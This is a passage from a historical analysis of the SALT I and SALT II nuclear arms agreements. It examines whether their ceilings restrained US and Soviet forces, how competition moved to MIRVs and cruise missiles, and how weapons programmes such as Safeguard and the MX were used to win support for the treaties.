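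That build-up did not happen. The United States still had 1,710 missile launchers in 1979. Its declared total of delivery vehicles was higher than Sloss's figure for 1975, but only because it included 573 bombers and his figure included 437. Most of that difference is probably due to SALT II counting aircraft in storage, since Carter had cancelled the only new bomber that could have added to the force.

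Sloss wrote that the limit of 1,320 MIRVed missiles "appears designed to accommodate planned U.S. programs". The United States could keep its 550 Minuteman IIIs and 496 Poseidons and still put 240 missiles on ten of the new Trident submarines, for a total of 1,286, which was 34 below the limit.

The 1974 limit never held the Soviets back, though Sloss thought it might. They had once deployed 250 to 300 missiles a year, and the limit would hold them to an average of about 120 with MIRVs. Earlier in 1974 they had also reportedly insisted on a figure of about 1,000 MIRVed launchers by 1979, which suggested that they could build many more by 1986. But they had only 752 in June 1979 and about 1,082 at the end of 1984.

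Sloss thought the two governments might have been able to negotiate lower limits, but that even a 25 per cent cut, to 1,800 delivery vehicles and 990 MIRVed missiles, would have made little strategic difference because each side would still have had more than enough weapons to retaliate. On his own figures, the United States would have had to give up 347 delivery vehicles and the Soviet Union 748, and by 1979 the United States would have been over the MIRV limit too. The lower ceilings would therefore have restrained both countries, even if Sloss was right that the restraint would have mattered little.

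### Stone's case against the SALT II ceilings

Jeremy Stone told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979 that Americans were tired of hearing that disarmament was coming soon. His testimony appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT II Agreement Being Denuded of Arms Control Benefits* (1979). The United States had about 10,000 warheads and would have more than 12,000 before the treaty expired, while the Soviet Union had 5,000 and could reach 10,000. Stone counted only about 100 significant Soviet cities, so the United States already had about 100 warheads for each. He thought both forces were near the point where more warheads would be of little use to either side.

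He said that SALT's agreements on offensive weapons had had little more provable effect on the arms race than scaffolding has on the shape of a building. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, supported the treaty but also saw little success. *The SALT Process* (Moynihan, 1979) quotes his testimony that there had been essentially no success in reducing offensive weapons, and that each side had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972.

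These totals alone do not show that the ceilings were slack. Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, acknowledged that growth without the treaties might have been faster or slower. Stone had better evidence from Carter, who told Congress on the night he returned from Vienna that SALT II "constrains none of the reasonable programs we've planned" (Ballotpedia, *Jimmy Carter's address to joint session of Congress (June 18, 1979)*). In the terms used here, Carter was saying that *P* did not exceed *C* for the United States.

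Carter had a motive to say so, since he needed the votes of senators who feared the treaty would weaken American forces. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff also testified that its effect on American programmes was "nominal", and the treaty's details support them. The text published by The American Presidency Project allowed up to 14 warheads on a submarine missile, while American ones carried about 8 or 10. It also allowed an average of 28 cruise missiles per bomber. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, a separate limit held existing types of bomber to 20 each, the most the Air Force planned to put on a B-52.

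Together, the limits also allowed far more warheads than Stone expected either country to have by 1985. A country could fill the sublimits with 820 ICBMs carrying 10 warheads each, 380 submarine missiles carrying 14 each, and 120 bombers carrying 28 cruise missiles each, for a total of 16,880 warheads. Even with only one warhead on each of its other 930 delivery vehicles, it would have nearly 18,000.

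### The 250 Soviet removals

According to Stone, SALT II did constrain the Soviet Union. He told the senators that Moscow had agreed to put fewer warheads on each missile than it might otherwise have done and to remove 250 delivery vehicles, while the United States had given up no programme he knew of. He called this "something for nothing". Paul Warnke, Carter's former chief negotiator, told Der Spiegel that the removals came to more than 10 per cent of the Soviet force.

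The declared forces support Warnke's claim. The Soviet Union had 2,504 delivery vehicles in June 1979 and would have had to remove 254 to meet the limit of 2,250. Article XI would have required it to remove the first 104 within six months of the treaty's entry into force and the other 150 during 1981. The United States was 33 over the same limit, although Carter said it would not have to give up any operational forces. Both can be true, because Article VI counted mothballed weapons and the Air Force had old bombers in storage.

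It is harder to say how much the 254 removals would have restrained the Soviets. Carter said some of the Soviet submarines involved dated from the early 1970s and had relatively new missiles, so they were not all due for scrap. He also claimed the treaty would leave the Soviets with a third fewer missile launchers and bombers in 1985 than if they kept building at their current rate. That implies a *P* of about 3,375, or some 870 more than they had. But the number of Soviet missile launchers had not grown since 1972, because new missiles had been replacing old ones. Carter's figure makes sense only if the Soviets would have kept most of their old weapons as the new ones arrived. The Federation of American Scientists later thought this plausible, because the Soviets tended to keep obsolete systems.

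The Soviets did not make the reduction that the treaty's defenders cited most often. The deadlines for it ran from the treaty's entry into force, which never happened, and in October 1984 the Soviet total was still above the ceiling.

### Warheads per missile and the forecasts

The cap on warheads per missile restrained the Soviets more clearly than the limit on delivery vehicles did, because their missiles were large enough to carry many more warheads than the cap allowed. SALT II limited the SS-18 to ten. Carter told Congress that this kept some 6,000 Soviet warheads from being aimed at the United States. Adding 6,000 warheads to the 308 SS-18s would have brought the total on each missile to about 29.

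Pentagon analysts had calculated that the SS-18 could carry 25 to 40 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists thought the Soviets would have stopped at about 14, because warheads powerful enough to destroy silos are heavy. On that estimate the cap prevented about 1,230 warheads, a fifth of Carter's figure. Both estimates put *P* above the ceiling. The Soviets also tried and failed to keep the right to put up to eight warheads on the SS-19, which suggests they expected to use it.

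In July 1979, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Soviets might deploy 13,000 to 18,000 nuclear weapons by 1985 if the Senate rejected SALT II, and 9,500 if it approved the treaty (Kaiser, 1979, *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel*). About 10,000 weapons in the larger force would be on systems accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos, compared with 6,000 in the smaller force.

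Only half of this forecast can be checked against later figures. The Federation estimated that the Soviet Union had about 9,200 ballistic missile warheads in 1984, close to Brown's estimate with SALT II in force. It also revised the 1979 figure up to 6,800, well above the 5,000 that Stone had used. The forecast without the treaty can't be checked this way, because both governments kept to most of the treaty's limits until 1986. Brown's range was 5,000 weapons wide, and he was defending the treaty when he gave it.

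The Federation's 1984 forecast was more alarming. It projected as many as 30,000 Soviet missile warheads by 1995 without the SALT limits and about 11,000 with them. The Federation explained that the larger number was what the Soviets could realistically achieve, not the most probable outcome, so the difference of 19,000 is an upper estimate of how much the limits would reduce the Soviet total. Sloss had drawn the same distinction ten years earlier, writing that both countries could certainly exceed 2,400 delivery vehicles but that it was much less certain either would have done so.

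The Soviets also gave an assurance about the Backfire bomber, which both sides had agreed to leave out of the ceilings. Brezhnev confirmed at Vienna that they would build no more than 30 a year. Carter described this to Congress as a safeguard against their tripling production. The limit matched the existing rate, so it restrained the Soviets only if they would otherwise have built faster.

### The MIRV sublimits

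The best evidence that a ceiling restrained the Soviet Union is its number of MIRVed ICBMs. The Soviets had 608 in June 1979 and almost 700 in 1980. In 1983 they put 30 SS-19s into silos that had held the older SS-11, which brought the total to 818, and then they stopped, just below the limit of 820. They still had 520 SS-11s that they could have replaced in the same way, and the Federation of American Scientists attributed the halt to SALT. The Soviets had been adding nearly 50 MIRVed ICBMs a year and at that pace would have passed 900 by the end of 1985, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that they had never wanted more than about 820 and had negotiated the limit to match.

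The United States was 270 launchers below this sublimit. It had 550 MIRVed ICBMs and planned to put any new ones in the same silos. The limit of 308 heavy missiles also didn't stop it from building anything it wanted. The Soviets already had 308 heavy missiles, and their conduct does not show whether they wanted more.

The limit of one new type of ICBM did not constrain the Americans, who planned to test only the MX before 1987. The Soviets' permitted new type was the SS-24, but they were also testing the SS-25, which they described as a modification of a 1960s missile. The Reagan administration called the SS-25 a probable violation. The technical data were disputed, so it was unclear whether the rule inconvenienced the Soviets or they found a way around it.

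The broader MIRV limits became tighter as the forces grew. In 1979 the United States was 154 below the limit of 1,200 MIRVed missiles. The seventh Trident submarine, due in September 1985, would have taken it to 1,214. The United States would then have had to give up 14 launchers for the treaty's last four months, although Carter had said the ceiling constrained nothing. If the treaty had been extended, the excess over the limit would have grown to about 160 missiles in 1992 and then disappeared as old Poseidon submarines retired. The Soviets had 1,082 and could still add 118.

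Doty said in 1975 that the ceilings would begin to matter only when the two countries reached them. In 1979 Stone's own organisation expected the treaty only to set high limits under which forces would keep growing. By 1984 it was defending those limits, arguing that letting them lapse would be "strategic lunacy" because the Soviets were pressing against them and had production lines ready. The combined limit of 1,320 on MIRVed missiles and cruise-missile bombers was the last to constrain forces. American plans would have brought the total to 1,313 at the end of 1985, when the treaty was due to expire. The bomber that put the United States over the limit entered service eleven months later.

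## How competition moved to the weapons left unlimited

A government that cannot build more of one weapon may build more of another. After the First World War the leading navies were competing in battleships, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers that each could own. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy all then built cruisers at or near the maximum size, and a conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit them. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on limits only in 1930. The navies would have built some of these ships anyway to replace old ones, but the treaty had freed money and shipyards for them.

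Critics of SALT thought it had channelled the nuclear competition in the same way. When an agreement caps a weapon that a government is still building more of, the government keeps its money, factories and engineers. Its armed forces still want what the extra weapons would have given them, so they turn to the next-best way of getting it. Under SALT, a country that wanted to threaten more targets could not add launchers, but it could put more warheads on the missiles it had.

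A cap shifts competition to unlimited weapons only if it changes which weapon a government buys. For example, a hypothetical country has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos and wants 3,000 warheads. It could build 2,000 more missiles and silos at $10 million each, for $20 billion. It could also put a new three-warhead missile in each existing silo at $12 million each, for $12 billion. It would choose the three-warhead missiles whether or not an agreement limited silos. If those missiles cost $25 million each, the total would be $25 billion and the country would prefer to build more silos, so a limit of 1,000 silos would push it towards three-warhead missiles.

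The United States chose MIRVs partly because they were a cheap way to add firepower. The 1972 freeze on launchers didn't block any that it planned to build, so the freeze could hardly have shifted American money from launchers to warheads. It is more plausible that the freeze shifted Soviet money this way, because the Soviet Union was still building launchers when the talks began.

### The MIRV programme before the talks

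In *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, the historian Kieninger (2016) traced the American decision on MIRVs through government archives. President Lyndon Johnson authorised the programme in January 1965. Officials justified it as good value for money and as a precaution against Soviet missile defences, which several warheads could overwhelm more easily than one. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara and the State Department opposed it because they expected the Soviets to respond with MIRVs of their own. In January 1967 State Department experts proposed a ban on testing any new type of strategic weapon, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted that this would require inspectors on Soviet soil.

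The United States flew its first MIRV test on 16 August 1968. Days later, the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia ended Johnson's plan to open arms talks that autumn. His negotiators had instructions to refer any Soviet proposal for a MIRV ban to Washington, so a ban had still been possible. Raymond Garthoff, an official who had helped prepare the talks, later argued that Johnson would have been willing to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and missile defences.

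By June 1969, five months into Nixon's presidency, the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more over the next year. Satellites and radar could detect a flight test but could not count the warheads on a missile in its silo. So for a ban they could check from a distance, the United States and the Soviet Union had to reach agreement before either had tested enough to have a working weapon.

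### Smith's proposal to stop

Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and later led the SALT delegation, circulated a plan in May 1969 called "Stop Where We Are". It would have frozen both countries' missiles, bombers and defences at their existing levels and banned the testing of MIRVs and other new warhead designs, but allowed laboratory research to continue. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* from that June, Smith estimated that 79 per cent of American land-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978 under the plan, compared with 44 per cent without any agreement.

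General Royal Allison, who represented the Joint Chiefs at the meeting, objected that a MIRV ban meant controlling technology, which he considered neither feasible nor desirable. Smith answered that controlling technology was the whole point of arms control. He argued that if agreements did not control technology, the arms race could continue and might cost even more.

They also disagreed about cheating. The CIA's representative said that a comprehensive freeze would be the easiest kind of agreement to verify, because any new deployment or test would be grounds for suspicion. Laurence Lynn of Kissinger's staff thought the United States would need better intelligence under a comprehensive freeze than under a looser agreement, because it would have no programmes of its own under way and could not answer a worrying Soviet move without breaking the agreement.

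Smith made his best-known argument on 17 July 1969, as recorded in another set of the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*. He warned that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", and that a government might then fool itself into thinking it had accomplished something. Kissinger, summing up, listed this as the main argument for a comprehensive agreement and verification as the main argument against one. The officials preparing SALT had therefore discussed channelling four months before the talks opened and almost three years before the two leaders signed anything.

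Smith's agency also predicted that, without a ban, the Soviets could put up to eight warheads on each SS-9, their largest missile, by 1978. In a memorandum to Kissinger that Kieninger quotes, Lynn argued that if 400 SS-9s could send 3,200 accurate warheads against the Minuteman silos, a MIRV ban "looks good", while the planned American defence, with a few hundred interceptors, looked ineffectual. The forecast was close to the 3,080 warheads that SALT II allowed on Soviet heavy missiles ten years later.

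In June, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Nixon called Smith's plan "a gimmick" that neither side would accept as a basis for negotiation, though it might be useful as propaganda. He asked General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether stopping tests for a year would bother him. Wheeler said it would, because the American tests had not yet produced a satisfactory weapon and the Soviet ones might have. When Nixon asked why MIRVs were important, Wheeler replied that they would let the United States hit more targets.

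In July Nixon told Smith to explore Soviet intentions without presenting the full range of possible agreements. When the talks opened in Helsinki that November, the delegation had no authority to raise MIRVs or even explore Soviet views on them. The Soviets did not raise them either. Smith thought they might have been waiting for Congress to force the Americans to raise the subject.

### The inspection demand of April 1970

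Pressure from Congress had been growing for a year. In April 1969 Edward Brooke, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, asked Nixon to propose an immediate moratorium on MIRV tests, and Kissinger advised Nixon that this would limit his options. In 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's resolution, which urged the president to propose that both countries immediately suspend further deployment of all offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The resolution was only advisory, and the administration rejected it, as Muskie recalled in the Congressional Record (1977).

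The State Department wanted to keep a MIRV ban possible. In the March 1970 memorandum *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, Spiers (1970) argued that a ban combined with very low levels of missile defence would serve American security best. But he was not sure the coming round of talks could produce one, and he recommended seeking a limited agreement to curb the SS-9 while probing what the Soviets would accept on MIRVs.

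In April the United States proposed a MIRV ban that would have prohibited testing and deployment but not production, and that required on-site inspection. The Soviets replied with a ban on production and deployment that permitted testing and involved no inspectors. Each side's proposal allowed the activity that side needed most. The Americans had almost finished their tests and could have gone on making MIRVs for storage, while the Soviets could have used further tests to catch up.

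Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger wrote the inspection demand so that the Soviets would refuse it and Congress would be satisfied. He shows that Nixon had privately called MIRVs the one issue on which he wanted to "hold the line". The tactic had a precedent. John McCloy, a veteran of earlier disarmament talks who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, had told the July 1969 meeting that Washington used to press harder for inspection the more the Soviets resisted. American officials had doubts about accepting inspectors themselves, but because Moscow always refused, the United States "picked up some kudos without having to be put on the spot".

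Some of those who demanded inspection were sincere, however. The CIA's representative said in July that everyone agreed a ban on MIRV *deployment* could not be verified from outside. The Pentagon also worried that the Soviets could convert air-defence missiles to shoot down warheads, and that the United States might then discover too late that it needed MIRVs. In June 1969 Nixon had talked about inspection as a bargaining position, saying the United States should get something in return for giving it up.

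A ban on *testing* had less need for inspectors, which undercuts the sincere explanation for the inspection demand. Kissinger himself had asked in July whether a test ban needed them at all. McCloy's committee and Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought American intelligence could safely monitor a MIRV ban without them. In June 1970, McCloy complained to Nixon that the April proposal left the United States open to criticism as unreasonable and led towards an agreement that would almost guarantee a new round of competition. His committee later suggested adding a ban on flight tests to the Soviet proposal. In a document published by the National Security Archive, the committee pointed out that Washington had never offered a test ban without on-site inspection. The administration never tried to trade away the inspection demand, even if it had intended it as a bargaining chip.

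Demands for foolproof inspection had a longer history in arms control. In *Vladivostok and Beyond* (1975), the lawyers Firmage and Henry argued that the United States had lost a great deal of security by holding out for it. They agreed with the Harvard law professor Abram Chayes that a government planning to cheat would face resistance from its own officials, but added that satellites and other remote means still had to provide the evidence. A ban on MIRV tests would have met that condition while testing was at an early stage.

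### Whether the Soviets would have agreed

Nixon forbade Smith to present "Stop Where We Are", so nobody found out how the Soviets would have answered. There are some signs that they were interested. Smith had heard in July 1969 that Soviet officials were saying the two countries could quickly agree on a MIRV test ban, although he dismissed such reports as probably "irresponsible chit-chat". The Soviets also wanted to avoid a costly race in missile defences, and they offered their own MIRV ban in April 1970.

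The Soviets had refused an American proposal for a freeze in 1964, when they were behind, and in 1969 they were behind in MIRVs. A ban on MIRV tests might have kept them behind permanently. The chances of a ban were probably best in the first half of 1969, when the United States had flown only a handful of tests. It completed its MIRV testing in the summer of 1970, and after that a ban on flight tests alone would have given it a monopoly.

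The Soviet offer of April 1970 was unattractive to the Americans because nobody could have checked a production ban from outside, and continued tests would have given the Soviets a working MIRV. But this explains only why the two offers made that month were incompatible, and Smith had wanted to make a different offer a year earlier.

### Warheads after 1972

Kissinger presented the omission of MIRVs as an advantage. In June 1972 he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Interim Agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where the United States was ahead. His deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the 1,710 missiles SALT allowed the United States would carry about 5,900 warheads, while those it allowed the Soviet Union would carry about 3,700. The American lead depended on the Soviets not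 having MIRVs.

In March 1973 James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, told the National Security Council that SALT I had slowed the expansion of Soviet forces but left the Soviets free to improve their weapons, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*. The Soviets were testing three new ICBMs, two of which had first flown after the agreement. They had not yet tested a MIRV, but their missiles could lift four times as much as the American ones and, with American technology, could eventually carry about 12,000 warheads. Schlesinger expected the Soviets to choose fewer, larger warheads, suited to destroying silos.

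Nixon asked whether the United States was holding back on anything because of the agreement. Admiral Thomas Moorer, who had succeeded Wheeler, said no, and Nixon told him he wanted no "nonsense on slowing down needed testing just to show good faith". Kissinger told the meeting that Nixon's refusal to limit MIRVs four years earlier had been "a very wise decision". That same month, according to Kieninger, Kissinger told the new head of the SALT delegation that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would create "an unbelievable strategic problem".

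The administration now wanted limits on MIRVs, which it had resisted in 1969. In the spring of 1973, Kissinger offered Nixon three versions in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. The first would have stopped all MIRVs on both sides and required the United States to give up its new Trident submarine missile. The second would have banned MIRVs on heavy ICBMs and allowed each side an equal number on light ones. The third would have kept MIRVs off Soviet ICBMs while the Americans retained their lead and the Trident.

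A State Department editorial note shows that the Soviets were by then proposing some limit on MIRVs themselves. But in May, Kissinger asked Brezhnev not to test MIRVs on land-based missiles, though the United States had already deployed its own. Brezhnev refused, and the Soviets began their MIRV tests that summer. Kissinger later admitted in private that the American position was so cynical it embarrassed him.

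The Soviets started to deploy multiple-warhead missiles in 1974 and, by Kieninger's account, added about 500 warheads a year to their ICBMs. The Vladivostok ceilings left room for many more. Firmage and Henry calculated that the Soviet land-based force could grow from 1,410 warheads to 6,700 or more by 1985. Some intelligence projections ran as high as 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, well above the roughly 9,200 that all Soviet ballistic missiles carried in 1984. The number of American warheads almost doubled between 1972 and 1979. Minuteman silos became more vulnerable, as Smith's agency had warned.

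Kissinger eventually accepted much of the criticism. In *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a 1983 essay in Time, he wrote that multiple warheads had been making SALT's traditional approach obsolete. Even equal numbers of missiles and warheads could favour whichever side attacked first.

### Cruise missiles and shorter ranges

The Interim Agreement covered only ballistic missiles, which arc through space. It did not limit cruise missiles, which are small pilotless jets that fly low through the atmosphere. In June 1972, weeks after Nixon signed the agreement, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird asked Congress for money to start developing a long-range cruise missile for submarines. The Air Force developed its own version from an earlier project for an armed decoy.

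Cruise missiles then became one of the main obstacles to SALT II. Ford and Kissinger did not want each missile to count as a launcher, while the Soviets objected to counting their Backfire bomber as a strategic weapon. Both disputes remained open after Vladivostok. Early in 1977 Carter suggested a quick agreement that would leave out both weapons and deal with them in a third round of talks. Each side would have had one weapon without limits for as long as the third round took.

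SALT II's limits on cruise missiles per bomber left the Air Force's plans intact. A protocol also banned deploying long-range cruise missiles on land and at sea, but it was due to expire at the end of 1981, before the United States expected to have any ready.

The timing of cruise missiles fits channelling better than the timing of MIRVs does, because Laird made his request just after Nixon signed a limit on ballistic missiles, although the limit did not come into force until October. But small, efficient jet engines and a guidance system that compared the ground below with stored maps had only recently made accurate long-range cruise missiles practical, so the armed forces might well have wanted them without SALT. It is also hard to name a programme that cruise missiles replaced, since the United States had no plans for more ballistic missile launchers in those years.

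SALT limited weapons that could reach the other superpower's territory from home, so the Soviet Union could still add shorter-range missiles. The SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, threatened Europe and Asia without counting against the ceilings. In 1977 Carter asked the Soviets to stop deploying it, remarking that it was hard to tell apart from the intercontinental SS-16. Here too the Soviets had another motive, since the SS-20 replaced older missiles already aimed at the same regions.

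### Whether SALT caused the shift

Kieninger writes that SALT I spurred the arms race and forced the Nixon administration to put more resources into strategic weapons, but his documents are better evidence of a missed opportunity than of this. The American MIRV programme was already seven years old when Nixon signed the agreement. Testing had finished in 1970, and the first submarine missiles with MIRVs had gone to sea in March 1971. The prospect of a ban might have sped up the tests, but 21 more had already been scheduled before the talks opened.

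The agreement could have affected how the Soviets added warheads. Once they could not dig new silos, modernising meant putting larger missiles with MIRVs into the silos they had. But the CIA had detected signs of a Soviet MIRV programme by June 1969, and Smith's agency made its forecast of eight warheads per missile that same month, when there was no limit on launchers and no certainty that there would be one. Design work on a missile that first flew in 1972 must also have begun years earlier. The Soviets would almost certainly have built MIRVs without SALT, and might have built more silos for them.

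In a Senate statement on 3 August 1972, printed in the Congressional Record, Muskie welcomed the ABM Treaty as the foundation of nuclear stability and said he would vote for it. He had hoped it would end the development of MIRVs, because their original purpose was to get through a large missile defence, which the treaty now ruled out. Instead, the Senate was taking up the agreements just after a military procurement bill that continued the offensive build-up. This was the context for his complaint about agreements that speeded up the race in whatever they did not cover.

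Five years later, as chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, Muskie had figures to support his argument. He said that since May 1972, spending on strategic defence had fallen substantially while spending on offensive weapons had grown faster. This is the best budgetary evidence for channelling, because the limits on missile defence did stop something the United States was building. But it is only a correlation. Trident and the B-1 bomber were expensive programmes with their own supporters, and Muskie did not show that the savings on strategic defence had paid for them.

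The survival of the MIRV programme can also be explained without channelling. By limiting Soviet defences, the treaty removed the public justification for MIRVs, but the military's main reason for wanting them remained. Wheeler had told Nixon in 1969 that the Joint Chiefs wanted MIRVs to hit more targets.

It is much easier to show that SALT failed to prevent the shift. Smith had predicted it and had a plan to stop it, and most government experts at the time thought MIRV tests could be monitored. The governments that decided what to negotiate were responsible for the failure, especially Nixon and Kissinger. A more ambitious SALT might have been impossible to conclude, but Soviet rejection of Smith's plan was not the reason Nixon and Kissinger left MIRVs out.

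The talks also helped the administration somewhat in defending the MIRV programme against critics in Congress. In July 1969 Kissinger suggested that if the administration left a MIRV moratorium out of its proposals, it could tell these critics that it had considered one and decided against it. By 1970 it could say it had offered a ban. How much this mattered depends on whether Congress would otherwise have stopped MIRVs, and the 72 votes for Brooke's resolution don't show whether it would have. The resolution called for both countries to stop together, so a senator could support it and still vote to fund MIRVs until the Soviets agreed.

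## Weapons programmes bought to secure a treaty

Governments can also buy weapons because they are negotiating. A government may fund a programme as a bargaining chip, hoping the other side will make concessions to stop it. It may also promise weapons to its own generals and legislators so that they will accept a treaty. A bargaining chip adds nothing lasting to the arsenal if the government trades it away, but the government is supposed to build the promised weapons after the treaty is signed.

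### Safeguard

In 1969 Nixon announced Safeguard, a missile defence system with up to twelve planned sites. Its official purpose was to protect American missiles and cities. But *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative at SALT, says its main purpose was to give the American negotiators leverage. Nitze lobbied for Safeguard on both grounds, and it survived in the Senate by one vote.

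Defence Secretary Melvin Laird also valued it as leverage. Hunt's *Melvin Laird and the Foundation of the Post-Vietnam Military, 1969–1973* (2015) quotes him telling Nixon in September 1971 that it was "the major lever we have on the Soviets". Yet Laird was still arguing for all twelve sites the following March, so he did not see it only as something to trade away. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office report that even a four-site version tended to win support in Congress only as a bargaining chip.

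The United States did trade away most of Safeguard. On 1 May 1972 Nixon authorised his negotiators to accept two sites for each country if the Soviets would include submarine launchers in the agreement on offensive missiles. Brezhnev had offered Kissinger much the same exchange in late April, with a ceiling of 950 Soviet submarine missiles. That ceiling probably restrained the Soviets, so trading Safeguard may have achieved something useful. On the day the two leaders signed, Laird ordered the Army to stop building the site at Malmstrom in Montana. The site at Grand Forks in North Dakota was then 90 per cent complete, and the United States shut it down in 1975.

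Nixon thought he had given up very little. In the State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant*, a transcript from June 1972, he said there would not have been "a prayer" of getting another ABM site through Congress without the agreement. If he was right, he had conceded to the Soviets something Congress would have denied him anyway.

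The agreement also led the administration to ask Congress for a site to defend Washington, which Nixon had not wanted. The treaty allowed each country to defend its capital, a right the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Laird had pressed for. Kissinger recalled that Laird had guaranteed in writing that Congress would pay for the Washington site. Nixon said he had never felt they should build it, but he had told congressional leaders that failing to do so after negotiating for it would send "the wrong signal to the Russians". Kissinger called the whole thing a mistake, and Congress refused to fund the site.

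### Cruise missiles

Cruise missiles began only partly as a bargaining chip. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1969–1972* (Poole, 2013) reports that on 2 June 1972, a week after SALT I was signed, the Joint Chiefs asked for faster work on a submarine-launched cruise missile as one of their conditions for endorsing the agreements. In 1973 Kissinger pressed the Pentagon to continue its programme for a long-range cruise missile for bombers, partly to have something to trade in SALT II.

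By the time the United States could have traded away the cruise missile, the government wanted to keep it. The historian Oyos writes that American officials saw cruise missiles as an inexpensive way to modernise the bomber force and refused to give them up. Carter relied on them even more after he cancelled the B-1 bomber.

Bargaining chips get harder to trade as a government spends money on them. Suppose a weapon costs $8 billion and is worth $6 billion to the armed forces. A government wouldn't buy it for its own sake, but might start building it as a bargaining chip. Once the government has spent $5 billion, finishing the weapon costs $3 billion and gives it a weapon worth $6 billion. The other side must now offer a concession worth more than $3 billion to get the weapon cancelled. Safeguard was easier to trade than cruise missiles because it was expensive, many experts doubted that it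 would work, and Congress was turning against it.

### Laird's conditions for SALT I

The Joint Chiefs set their terms for supporting SALT I before Nixon signed it. On 25 May 1972, with Nixon already in Moscow, they objected to a Soviet demand to leave some older missile submarines out of the count. Poole describes telephone calls that afternoon and evening about how to word their consent. The Chiefs first said they would "acquiesce" if the United States accelerated its offensive programmes. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, asked for a warmer endorsement, and the Chiefs agreed to "in accord" but kept the condition.

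In their letter of 2 June, they asked for "assurances" of better intelligence, modernised forces and vigorous research, and opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests. On 6 June Laird told reporters that he could not support the agreements if Congress refused money for the new Trident missile submarine and other offensive weapons.

Nixon supported the weapons but disliked the threat. He told Secretary of State William Rogers that Laird had been "too belligerent, too threatening", though he understood that Laird was speaking to his own constituency. Explicitly linking the agreements to the weapons might provoke opponents of the weapons, and Rogers feared it would also encourage hawks to delay approving the agreements until they had seen the defence budget. The three men agreed that Rogers should tell the Senate that the agreements and the weapons were each justified in their own right.

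| Programme | Position before SALT I | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trident submarine | Pentagon accelerated it in December 1971 | Congress funded the faster schedule; first one operational in 1981 |
| B-1 bomber | In development | Congress funded it in 1972; Carter cancelled it in 1977; Reagan revived it |
| Submarine-launched cruise missile | Early concept work | Laird requested development money in June 1972; the programme continued |
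| Washington ABM site | Advance preparation only | Congress refused to fund it |

The two most expensive weapons in the package were therefore under way before the agreements. According to Hunt, cutting back Safeguard after the agreements would save about $700 million in the 1973 financial year and the new work Laird proposed would cost about $168 million, leaving an immediate net saving of more than $500 million. Congress gave the Pentagon about $6 billion less than Nixon had requested in January, although it funded both Trident and the B-1.

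Laird's threat may still have protected those two programmes. Some senators saw no reason to speed up Trident and suspected it was a bargaining chip, which Laird denied. But the Senate approved both the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement by 88 votes to 2, so not many senators could have made their votes conditional on new weapons programmes. The administration mainly needed to keep the Joint Chiefs from publicly opposing the agreements.

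Nitze feared that SALT would have the opposite effect, because Congress might conclude that the arms race was over and stop paying for the weapons that gave negotiators leverage. He thought the administration should have tied the Interim Agreement to commitments to modernise American forces. He had some reason to worry, since Haig told Nixon before the agreement, in a conversation transcribed by the State Department, that they could not put certain strategic forces into that year's budget while the talks were going on.

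### MX and the votes for SALT II

Carter promised in the 1976 campaign to cut $5 billion to $7 billion from the defence budget. In June 1979, shortly before signing SALT II in Vienna, he announced that the United States would develop the MX missile. "Never has a major weapon system been so tangibly encouraged by a SALT treaty," the Federation of American Scientists wrote. It reported Defence Secretary Harold Brown's testimony that Carter had reassured him that they would find a suitable way to base the missile, so that the announcement could come before the summit. The Pentagon was still working on the design that summer.

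Carter also used the treaty to justify the missile. He planned to protect the MX by moving it around, but told Congress that without the SALT II limits the Soviets could build enough warheads to threaten any land-based system. Jeremy Stone said this was one of the poorest arguments an administration had ever made about strategic weapons. The treaty would expire before the Air Force deployed the first MX, and American negotiators would then have to seek new Soviet concessions to keep the missile safe.

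Senators next asked for more spending on conventional forces. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat influential on defence, made his support for the treaty depend on major increases for NATO and wanted the defence budget to grow by 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Foreign Relations Committee that a consensus for more military spending was "a benefit that will come out of these hearings". John Stennis, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, had to remind its members that they were not there to authorise the defence budget.

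Nunn had this influence because Carter was short of a two-thirds majority. By General Rowny's count, Carter needed about 12 more votes, and most of them would have to come from senators who worried about American weakness. On 17 December, Carter wrote to a group of senators that included Nunn (Carter, 1979, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*). He welcomed their praise for what he and Brown had said about the five-year defence programme, and said he hoped to find common ground for ratifying the treaty promptly.

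Five days earlier Carter had announced a plan to increase the defence budget by about 4.5 per cent a year after inflation. NATO members had already agreed in 1977 to aim for 3 per cent. Over five years, the difference adds up to about a quarter of one year's defence budget, which is a rough upper estimate of what he was offering for the treaty. The actual figure was probably lower, since Iranian militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran in November and support for defence spending was rising anyway. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan came later that month, so it does not explain the plan.

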